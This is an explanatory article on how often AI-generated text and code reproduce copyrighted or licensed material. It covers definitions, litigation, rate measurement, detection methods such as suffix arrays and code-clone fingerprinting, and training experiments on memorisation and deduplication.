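# How often AI-generated text and code reproduce copyrighted or licensed material word for word

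## What counts as reproducing copyrighted or licensed material

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and source code, much of it under copyright. The models' output usually matches no existing document for more than a short phrase, but sometimes a model reproduces a paragraph of a novel, most of a news article or a function from a software project word for word, or with a few words changed.

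The best-known dispute over such copying began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints one of the newspaper's exhibits, which sets GPT-4 output beside a Times investigation of New York's taxi trade. The two texts match paragraph after paragraph, though the model drops "signature" from "its signature yellow cabs" and skips a paragraph on what the city earned from taxi licences. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". By the summer of 2026, more than a hundred lawsuits over alleged infringement by generative AI were pending, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). How often copying happens matters in many of these disputes, and the answer depends on what counts as a copy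 and what total the number of copies is divided by.

### How a passage ends up in the weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the task with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Many people will complete "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" with "foolishness", some because they remember the book and some because the phrasing suggests an opposite. A model can produce the word for either reason, so that word alone does not show whether the model memorized the book.

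The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that start random. During training, the model receives a passage, say a few lines of *Pride and Prejudice*, and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training software compares each prediction with the token Austen used and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, then moves on to the next batch of text.

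Adjustments from many different sentences can teach a model grammar, but repeated adjustments towards one sentence can make it memorise that sentence. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that the patterns in a model range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that at the specific end the pattern is the memorised text. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test on Llama 3, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, using Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave every later word more than 90%. The high probability for "furiously" suggests memorisation, because general knowledge of English would hardly make that word likely after "ideas sleep".

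A long verbatim passage is stronger evidence of memorization than a short one, because the probability of generating a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the arithmetic for 50 tokens in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Even a model that assigns 90% probability to each correct token has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the exact passage (0.9^50). At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%. When a passage could have been worded many other ways, near-certainty at every token almost always means that the model's weights encode it.

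### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Much of the later literature uses Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. *Extraction* occurs when a user intentionally obtains such a copy by prompting. *Regurgitation* occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. If a student asks for help with an essay and receives a paragraph of somebody's article, that is regurgitation but not extraction.

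*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A regurgitated passage shows that the model had memorised it, but a failed attempt to extract a passage doesn't rule out memorisation, because the passage may still be in the weights and a better prompt might extract it.

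The definition also excludes an image model's drawing of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, because no training picture shows that scene, although the character may still raise a copyright problem. Text that the model copies from the prompt doesn't count either. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and told it to repeat the text, which it did. It did equally well with a parody they had just written, beginning "Spice... The final seasoning". Its repetition of the monologue is not evidence of memorisation, because the prompt contained the text. The definition doesn't specify how much text is "substantial" or how close is "near-exact", so researchers set a match threshold, commonly 50 tokens.

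ChatGPT continued the Times articles with sentences that were not in the prompt. Some critics nevertheless think the prompt is mostly responsible for the copying, even in the serious cases. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the Times might as well sue the makers of toothpicks, since anyone who measures a toothpick finely enough, and translates the measurements into letters in the right way, can read the day's front page off it. But a toothpick can yield any text this way, so all the information comes from the person measuring.

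*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. It notes that researchers who recover *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with pieces of the book bring prior knowledge and a good deal of effort. It argues that their procedure cannot show whether the model is like a drive that holds a file or like one from which an expert could restore a deleted file. This seems too strong as a technical claim, because a continuation that was not in the prompt must exist in the weights in some form, which is also the U.S. Copyright Office's view. Whether the model is legally a copy is a separate question, on which courts have split. But the critics are right that a successful attack does not show how often an ordinary user would see the passage.

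Memorisation researchers have similar worries. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) explains that he studied memorisation as a security problem, like the one a hospital would create by releasing a model trained on patient records. He says lawyers now cite his papers as evidence both for and against infringement. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds that claims based on this literature do not always address whether the evidence came from a valid extraction procedure.

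### Text from the weights and text from the web

Many chatbots can also search the web, which gives them a second way to copy. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents during the conversation and places their text in the prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how Anthropic's Claude, when asked which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, can write several search queries, receive the full text of articles from CBS or *Billboard*, and use them to answer. If the answer repeats a paragraph of *Billboard*, the model has done much the same as in the *Star Trek* test and need not have memorised anything.

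Text copied from a model's weights can look the same to a reader as text copied from a fetched web page, but the two raise different legal questions. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the trade site PPC Land, links copying from the weights to questions about the training data and the model, and copying from a fetched page to questions about the crawler, the search index and the product. Its example of the second kind is CNN's May 2026 complaint against the search company Perplexity. According to CNN, Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was still on the screen.

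A test of memorisation has to run with search switched off, while a test of what customers actually receive has to leave it on. Results from the second kind of test will mix memorised text with text found by search unless the tester can separate them. Publication dates help, since an article that first appeared after training ended cannot have come from the model's weights. Coding assistants need similar care because they often read the files a programmer has open, and a suggestion that repeats one of those files is not evidence about the training data.

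### Copyright, licences and plagiarism

Copying a passage does not automatically infringe copyright. In US law, the owner has to show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Copyright protects an author's particular way of expressing something, but not facts, ideas, procedures or methods, so courts filter out the unprotected material and compare what is left. Haviv and colleagues describe protection as a scale from thin to thick. A news report that mostly conveys facts has thin protection, which covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. A novel has thick protection, which can extend to its characters and story structure even if someone changes all the words. Code often contains elements whose function dictates their form, such as standard interface declarations, and these may have no protection.

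A count of word-for-word matches will therefore include some lawful copying and miss some unlawful copying. ChatGPT has reproduced an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which is not protected by copyright. A model might also output Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, now in the public domain in the United States, text that its developer has paid for, or a quotation that qualifies as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. The length of a match is also a poor guide to whether it infringes. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that one court found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another held the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" uncopyrightable.

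With source code, the question is more often whether the user has complied with a licence. Programmers who publish code usually attach a licence that lets anyone use it on certain conditions. A *permissive* licence sets few conditions. The MIT licence, for example, allows copying, modification and sale, provided that the copyright notice and the licence text are included in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A *copyleft* licence sets stricter conditions. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a program derived from the licensed code must also offer that program under the GPL and make its source code available. Someone who keeps the program private doesn't have to do either. If code is published without a licence, other people have no general permission to reuse it, even if it is easy to download.

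When a coding assistant outputs a memorised function without its licence notice, the user doesn't know that the code comes with conditions. Whether the user then breaks the licence depends on how much protected code the assistant copied and what the user does with it.

*Plagiarism*, which is separate from infringement, means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Universities, publishers and employers police it under their own rules. A student who hands in an out-of-copyright page of Woolf as original work has plagiarised without infringing copyright. If a website prints a new song's lyrics in full and credits the songwriter, it has not plagiarised but may well have infringed. Plagiarism also covers ideas, which copyright does not protect. The two sets of rules are closest on attribution, since leaving out the credit breaches the MIT licence.

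### Four meanings of "how often"

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 ordinary requests in a day and one answer contains a copied passage. A tester takes ten novels from the chatbot's training data, cuts each into ten equal passages and prompts the chatbot twice with the opening of each passage, for 200 attempts in total. The chatbot completes six passages from novel A, three on both tries and three on only one, for nine successes. It completes one passage from novel B on one of the two tries, and none from the other eight novels.

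| What "how often" can mean | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that contain a copy | 1 of 10,000 ordinary answers | 0.01% |
| Share of works from which anything comes back | 2 of 10 novels | 20% |
| Share of one work recovered | 6 of 10 passages of novel A | 60% |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 10 of 200 attempts | 5% |

All four describe the same model. Rijo reports a real spread of this sort from the New York litigation. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million logged conversations, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts, whose prompts were designed to extract the works, got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case and recovered on average less than 4.4% of each.

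Each rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as whose requests are counted. Adding the tester's 200 outputs to the day's ordinary answers raises the first rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Averages can also hide differences between works. The tester recovered 7% of the text across the ten invented novels, but the share recovered from each individual novel was higher or lower than that. Cooper and colleagues criticise earlier research for typically reporting average rates, since infringement concerns specific works. They tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

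The success rate per attempt should be reported with the number of attempts. If a prompt reproduces a passage with probability *q* each time, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 5% per try, 14 tries give a slightly better than even chance; at 0.1%, it takes about 700. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as extractable only relative to a stated number of queries and a stated probability of success. More tries also raise the share of works from which some text is extracted. With fifty tries per passage instead of two, the tester might have extracted text from a third novel.

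The share of a work that a model reproduces can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the text came out in one piece. Cooper criticises a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for reporting that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. That figure combines matching runs as short as five words from 100 outputs per excerpt of the book, and a reader would need a copy of the book to put the fragments in order.

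## How copied passages are detected

Measuring any of these rates starts with comparing a model's output to existing text. A tester who already suspects a source, as the New York Times did, only needs to compare the output with that source. Finding an unknown source is harder because a copied passage could come from any of several billion documents.

### Searching a training corpus for exact matches

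Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. The usual structure is a *suffix array*. Take a corpus of six words, "the cat sat on the mat". A suffix is everything from one word to the end, so this corpus has six suffixes, from the full sentence down to "mat" alone. The software sorts them alphabetically and stores the position where each one starts:

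2 (cat sat on the mat), 6 (mat), 4 (on the mat), 3 (sat on the mat), 1 (the cat sat on the mat), 5 (the mat)

Because the list is in alphabetical order, all occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other. To look up "the", the software goes to the middle of the list, checks whether "the" comes before or after that entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Even a list of 4.6 trillion entries needs only about 42 of these steps.

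*Infini-gram* (2024) applies the method to 5 trillion tokens from four public collections of training data: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. The index takes seven bytes per token. On RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, the software takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count how many times a phrase occurs.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to trace whole chatbot answers. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, and searches all 3.2 billion documents on which a model trained. It has five steps:

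1. From each token of the answer, the tool finds the longest run that appears word for word in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones and ends every run at a full stop or line break.
2. It keeps the runs with the rarest combinations of tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length, so an answer of 458 tokens has 23.
3. For each of these runs, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
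4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation.

The first step is fast because the list is sorted, which lets the tool find the longest match with a single lookup. The tool looks up the entire rest of the answer from a given point. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the longest match for its opening must be in one of the two entries on either side of where it would be. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

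OLMoTrace is designed to help users explore where a model may have learned something, not to count copies. It highlights plain facts, such as the year the Space Needle was built for, and it splits a copied paragraph into separate sentences because a match can't continue past a full stop. Its developers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

To measure copying, researchers often record the longest run of tokens that each output shares with the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) also checks how often that run occurs in the training data. One test covers 1,767 unprompted outputs that contained long matches, all from Comma, a model trained on the public Common Pile collection. The first 50 tokens of the run occurred only once in the training data for 18% of these outputs, and at least 100 times for 40%. The full run occurred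 only once for half of them. Searching for just the first 50 tokens may therefore return a hundred possible sources when the full run would identify one.

Most companies behind production models don't publish their training data, so outside testers search public web collections for the models' output instead. A match means the text existed before the model wrote it. These searches tend to undercount copying because the source may be a book or code repository that the collection lacks.

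### Near-verbatim matches and the 50-token threshold

A single changed word ends an exact match. Suppose a novel contains this invented passage of 62 words:

> The ferryman kept his accounts in chalk on the inside of the cabin door, and every spring the damp erased them, so nobody in the village could say for certain who owed him what. He did not seem to mind. In a good year he charged for the horses and let the riders cross for nothing.

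A chatbot outputs the passage with three changes: "for sure" instead of the novel's "for certain", "took money for the horses" instead of "charged for the horses", and "free" instead of "for nothing". That leaves three matching runs of 32, 18 and 8 words. Whether a detector flags the passage depends on its match threshold, the shortest run that counts as copying.

| Match threshold | Runs that count | Share of the output counted as copied |
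|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 32, 18 and 8 words | 94% |
| 16 words | 32 and 18 words | 81% |
| 30 words | 32 words | 52% |
| 50 tokens (about 37 words) | none | 0% |

The strictest test misses this output, although any reader would call it a copy. The most lenient test detects it, but would also flag an unrelated story containing the words "he did not seem to mind".

Near-verbatim alignment allows for small changes by computing an *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the distance is five word edits, or 8% of the passage's length. A test that tolerates 10% would treat all 62 words as one match, well above 50 tokens. It would still miss a thorough paraphrase, which shares few words with the original in the same order.

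The 50-token threshold comes from experiments on extraction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* recounts that in 2022 Carlini and colleagues gave models 50 to 500 tokens of a training document and counted a success if the next 50 tokens matched. Another group used 32 tokens. Cooper now describes 50 as the field's standard minimum, and explains that researchers consider a false claim of memorisation far worse than a missed case.

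The length of a match matters because a model can produce short runs of text by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose a model has never seen a passage but is good enough at English to give each correct next token a probability of one half. It would complete a run of five words, or about seven tokens, once in 128 attempts, and a run of 50 tokens less than once in a quadrillion attempts. This is also Cooper's main objection to the five-word threshold in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

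The calculation fails for text that is much more predictable than ordinary prose. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a small OLMo model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it completed the next 25. Many of the passages it completed were licence notices and other boilerplate, such as a comment beginning "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors". The model may well have memorised these notices, but thousands of files contain them, so a match is weak evidence of which file the model learned from.

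### Comparing source code

Programmers and language models usually adapt the code they copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard scale with four grades of *code clone*. The examples below are variants of a loop that adds up prices: `total = 0`, then `for p in prices: total += p`.

| Grade | What differs from the original | Example |
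|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Only spacing, layout and comments | The same loop with a new comment |
| Type 2 | Names, fixed values or data types | `s = 0`, then `for x in costs: s += x` |
| Type 3 | Some statements added, removed or changed | The same loop, skipping negative prices |
| Type 4 | The whole implementation, though the result is the same | `total = sum(prices)` |

An exact search finds Type 1 clones once it ignores spacing and comments. Type 2 clones are harder, because each renamed variable breaks the match. Plagiarism detectors for programming courses faced this problem long before language models did. MOSS, one of the best known, uses a method called *winnowing*:

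1. The software strips out comments and spacing.
2. It cuts the remaining code into overlapping pieces of, say, five characters, and converts each piece into a number called a hash. Identical pieces always have identical hashes.
3. It slides a window along the list of hashes, four at a time, and keeps the smallest in each window. From the hashes 61, 23, 88, 40, 95, the first window keeps 23 and so does the second. The numbers it keeps are the file's fingerprints.
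4. It looks up these fingerprints in an index of other files, starting with the rarest, and ranks the files by the share of fingerprints they have in common.

With these settings, any run of eight characters that two files share will produce at least one common fingerprint. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints that overlap it, so the others still match.

JPlag, another detector for student programs, removes names altogether. It converts each program into a sequence of labels such as "start of loop" and "assignment". It then finds the longest sequence that two programs share, sets it aside and looks for the next longest. Renaming every variable doesn't change the result, but two short programs written independently can also match because they have the same structure. Commercial snippet scanners similarly compare a company's code with an index of open-source projects and report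 the licence of each project that matches.

Winnowing slows down in proportion to the size of the collection, which is a problem with billions of files. Gurioli and colleagues therefore trained a small model to pick the 100 most likely sources, and used winnowing only to rank those. They tested the system on fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets after replacing some of the names with random strings. A score of 100 means that the true source always came first, and a score of 50 means that it typically came second. On 60-token fragments, about six lines of code, the new system scored 89.6, compared with 44.3 for OLMoTrace's exact matching. On seven-token fragments, exact matching did better, scoring 26.1 to the new system's 10.5, because fragments that short rarely contain a renamed variable.

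These scores probably overstate how well all the tools work, because the true source was always in the collection and only about a fifth of the frequently repeated names changed. The experiment also did not measure how often a tool would name a source for code that has none.

### When similar code rules out independent creation

Two programmers who solve the same simple problem can easily write nearly the same function, and so can a language model. Under US copyright law, a court can infer copying even without evidence that the defendant had access to the work, if the two works show *striking similarity*, a resemblance too close for independent creation to explain. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how closely generated code must resemble existing code before independent creation can no longer explain the match.

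One study tested WizardCoder, a model with 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights), because its training data was known. The study drew 10,000 Python functions from that data. It took another 10,000 from projects whose licences had kept them out of the training data, after removing any function that resembled one the model had seen. The model received the start of each file, the function's name and a description of what it does, and had to write the rest.

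Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups. The model's output was usually closer to the original for functions it had seen, but some unseen functions also came back identical. Xu and colleagues therefore combined four conditions:

- the original function is longer than ten lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, which rises with every branch and loop, is above 3;
- the generated code scores above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity;
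- at least one comment is identical.

The comments matter because programmers word them freely, while much of the code depends on the task. In the first experiment, 24 functions met all four conditions, and all of them were in the model's training data. Because the researchers had chosen the conditions after looking at these results, they repeated the test with new functions and added a second model. This time 33 outputs met the conditions, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then examined the 33 pairs, and on average each ruled out independent creation in 32.

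This is good evidence that code meeting the standard is copied. The panel's judgment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel saw only pairs that had already met the standard and had no chance to reject a coincidence. The standard must also miss many copies, since it excludes every function of ten lines or fewer and every copy without a matching comment. It flagged only 0.24% of the functions that WizardCoder had seen, so a rate based on it is best read as a minimum.

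### The probability of generating a passage

All these methods examine text that a model has already produced, so they may miss a memorised passage because nobody prompted the model enough times. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* avoids this problem by calculating how likely the model is to produce the passage.

The tester splits a known passage into an opening and a continuation, typically of 50 tokens each, and runs the model once over both. This gives the probability of each token in the continuation, given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is *p*, the chance that the model generates the exact continuation in one attempt.

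The earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, can be turned around to give the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance *c*:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the chance of generating the whole passage in one attempt (*p*) is about 0.5%, and it takes 446 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating it at least once. If each token has a probability of 0.99, three attempts are enough.

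Earlier tests usually made one attempt per passage, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step. Such a test can miss passages that the model would sometimes reproduce under random sampling. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, the output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the original there. After the correct 37th token, every remaining token of the original would have been the most probable. With random sampling, the full passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing.

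Testing each passage once can understate how much a model will reproduce over many attempts. In a test of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, a single attempt per email extracted 1.3% of them from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while very many attempts extracted a maximum of about 9%. The single-attempt figure can also overstate what someone would extract in only a few tries. If a passage counts only when the chance of extracting it is at least 50%, random sampling needs more than 17 attempts per passage to reach 1.3%.

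Cooper and colleagues used this method on books, moving the 50-token test along the text and setting a minimum *p* of 0.1%. Reaching that minimum requires an average probability of about 87% for each token. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the same product of token probabilities to models that do not write strictly from left to right.

Calculating the probability that a model will reproduce a passage word for word requires the passage itself and the model's probability for each of its tokens. Open-weight models provide these probabilities, but chatbot services generally don't. The method is also hard to extend to near-verbatim copies, because an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of every variant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 2.5 million variants that differ in just one token.

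### Completing text that was not in the training data

A high probability does not show how the model learned the passage. The Stanford AI Lab gives an example from Pythia 6.9B, which correctly completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that document, also completed the list, so the model had presumably learned the abbreviations elsewhere.

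Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it completed the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

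The main reason is that the deletion was too narrow. Liu and colleagues searched the remaining data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found a near-duplicate of every one, which the exact filter had missed because of small differences. They then used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The new model completed only about 1%, mostly patterns that it could continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed the missing text creatively.

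They also showed that someone could exploit the gap on purpose. They took a tweet by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that was too recent for the models to have seen, and made copies with about half the tokens replaced at random. After further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the tweet word for word, although no copy contained a long run of it.

A developer could search its training data for an article, truthfully report no exact match, and still have a model that reproduces the article. A long completion that matches someone's text is strong evidence that the model learned from some version of it, but weaker evidence about which version. If dozens of websites have quoted a news story, the model may have learned the words from any of them without being trained on the newspaper's own page.

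### Negative controls

The prompt can also cause a match even when it does not quote the source. Cooper gives the invented example of a book containing the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The tester's prompt summarises the scene, mentioning a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model following this summary could easily write the same eight words without having memorised the book. Discarding five-word phrases that appear in both the prompt and the output would not remove this match, because the prompt contains no five consecutive words from the sentence.

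A *negative control* shows how many matches arise without copying from the training data. The tester runs the same procedure, with the same kind of prompt and match threshold, on text that the model cannot have seen. Any matches are false positives, so the result for the training data is evidence of copying only if it is clearly higher. Books published after the model's training ended are a natural choice. A weaker alternative is to keep the same text and test a different model that did not train on it. The unseen functions in LiCoEval are also a negative control.

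The probability method's developers tested it by comparing the Enron emails, which were in Pythia 2.8B's training data, with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not. For 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the spam emails, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the email's continuation within 500,000 attempts. Spam and office email are different kinds of writing, so the comparison is not perfect, but a gap of that size is hard to explain without memorisation.

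With a good control, even short matches can be useful evidence. *Memorization or Lucky Guesses* (Veerbeek, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 and an older Google model, mT5, would complete excerpts from thousands of Dutch news articles in mC4, a public web collection. Dutch publishers' articles appear online much less often than those of the New York Times and are less likely to be reproduced in full. The excerpts included standard phrases that a publication prints repeatedly. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on material from after the models' training. They also used a survival model, in which each match lasts until the completion first differs from the original.

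The models were significantly more likely to complete repeated phrases specific to one publication. This can help a small publisher show that a model trained on its pages, although a stock phrase from the end of an article is not the kind of writing that copyright mainly protects. Such phrases also make it hard to use new articles as a clean control. A newspaper that has used the same closing line for years will also print it in new articles, so a model could complete the line in an article it has never seen.

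## Experiments on why models memorise

A negative control can show that a model memorised a passage. To learn why it memorised that passage and not another, researchers also need to know how often the passage occurred in training, and companies rarely disclose this. Researchers therefore study models with public training data, or train their own on text they have chosen.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

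In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo family, four open-weight models trained on the Pile that range from 125 million parameters to 6 billion (GPT-J). They applied their 50-token completion test to passages from the Pile, where 50 tokens average about 25 words.

Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the experiment used two samples. The first was random. The second included many heavily repeated passages, because a random sample would contain almost none that occur hundreds of times.

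On the second sample, GPT-J completed 33% of passages when the prompt contained 50 tokens and 65% when it contained 450. A tenfold increase in model size raised the completion rate by about 19 percentage points. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies in the Pile. The rate rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. The model with 2.7 billion parameters, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times.

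As a negative control, the researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-2, which had been trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

These percentages are far too high for the Pile as a whole because the sample favoured repeated text. On the random sample, with 950 tokens of context, GPT-J completed 7% of passages, the largest GPT-2 2% and the smallest GPT-Neo 4%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from these results that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. An earlier attack on GPT-2, which did not prompt the model with its training data, had identified only about 600 memorised passages, or 0.00000015% of the data. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from the prompts. Few people give a chatbot 950 tokens of a document and ask it to continue, so the 1%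 estimate is a poor guide to everyday output.

Model size reliably predicts memorisation only within a family of models. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that partly overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about 500 times smaller. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was careful data preparation or different data. More recently, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of their test books than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size and performs better on standard benchmarks.

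### Removing duplicates from the training data

If repetition causes memorisation, deleting the repeats should reduce copying. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), using C4, a collection of web pages in which one 61-word blurb about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more, and one on a version without near-duplicate documents.

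Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted the tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | Share of output tokens in copied runs |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 without making the models worse at predicting new text, and many developers have since adopted some form of it. Carlini and colleagues tested the same three models and found that deleting repeated strings lowered the completion rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that the filters missed some versions of the most common texts.

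Lee and colleagues also point out that attributions often recur across many documents, so a filter that deletes repeated strings may delete the credit and keep the text it belongs to. The same could happen to a licence notice at the top of thousands of source files.

### Inserting chosen passages during training

Passages that occur often also tend to be unusual in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. When Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of Google models trained on C4, passages with about 140 copies were easier to complete than passages with 160 to 200. The passages with about 140 copies were mainly blank space. To avoid this problem, researchers can insert passages they choose into the training data a fixed number of times.

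In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) started from versions of Pythia saved partway through training. They continued training each version twice, once on the original data and once with added passages from web pages published after the Pile was assembled. Any difference between the two models must come from the added passages.

After seeing a 256-token passage once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of it. That result came from training batches of 128 sequences. The model reproduced fewer tokens with larger batches, because each passage then has less effect on the weight update. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 sequences.

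Huang and colleagues also looked at passages that the same model completed although they seemed rare in the Pile. About half were filled-in templates. Some of the others had many copies with different spacing or punctuation, which an exact count had missed, and some followed a pattern such as a numbered list. The researchers concluded that memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion in models of this size.

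The experiment also linked memorisation to general ability. Versions of the same model saved later in training memorised longer stretches of the inserted passages, even with the same number of exposures. Passages were usually harder to memorise when the researchers had shuffled their tokens. A likely explanation is that a model that predicts English well needs to store less of each passage.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab studied how a model reproduces the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". They replaced parts of the model's internal computation to see which output tokens changed. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley in the prompt, but "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it, so the model could fill in some of the sentence from ordinary knowledge of English. The model also produced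 the same ending for a prompt about "Mr and Mrs Weasley", so a user doesn't have to quote a memorised text accurately to make the model reproduce it.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages from books, Wikipedia articles and other texts up to 256 times, choosing at random how often each passage appeared. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a passage, as earlier work would suggest. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the training data.

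Memorisation also depended on when in training the passages appeared. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the forgetting. The researchers estimated how updates from other training data affected passages that Pythia models had memorised. For passages with more than five copies, those updates tended to undo the memorisation, so the model needed further copies to restore it. The updates interfered much less with passages memorised from five copies or fewer. Each group had only 32 passages, and some of the rare passages may have had near-duplicates that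 the count missed. When the researchers repeated the exact-match test on an earlier list of memorised passages, 10–20% failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

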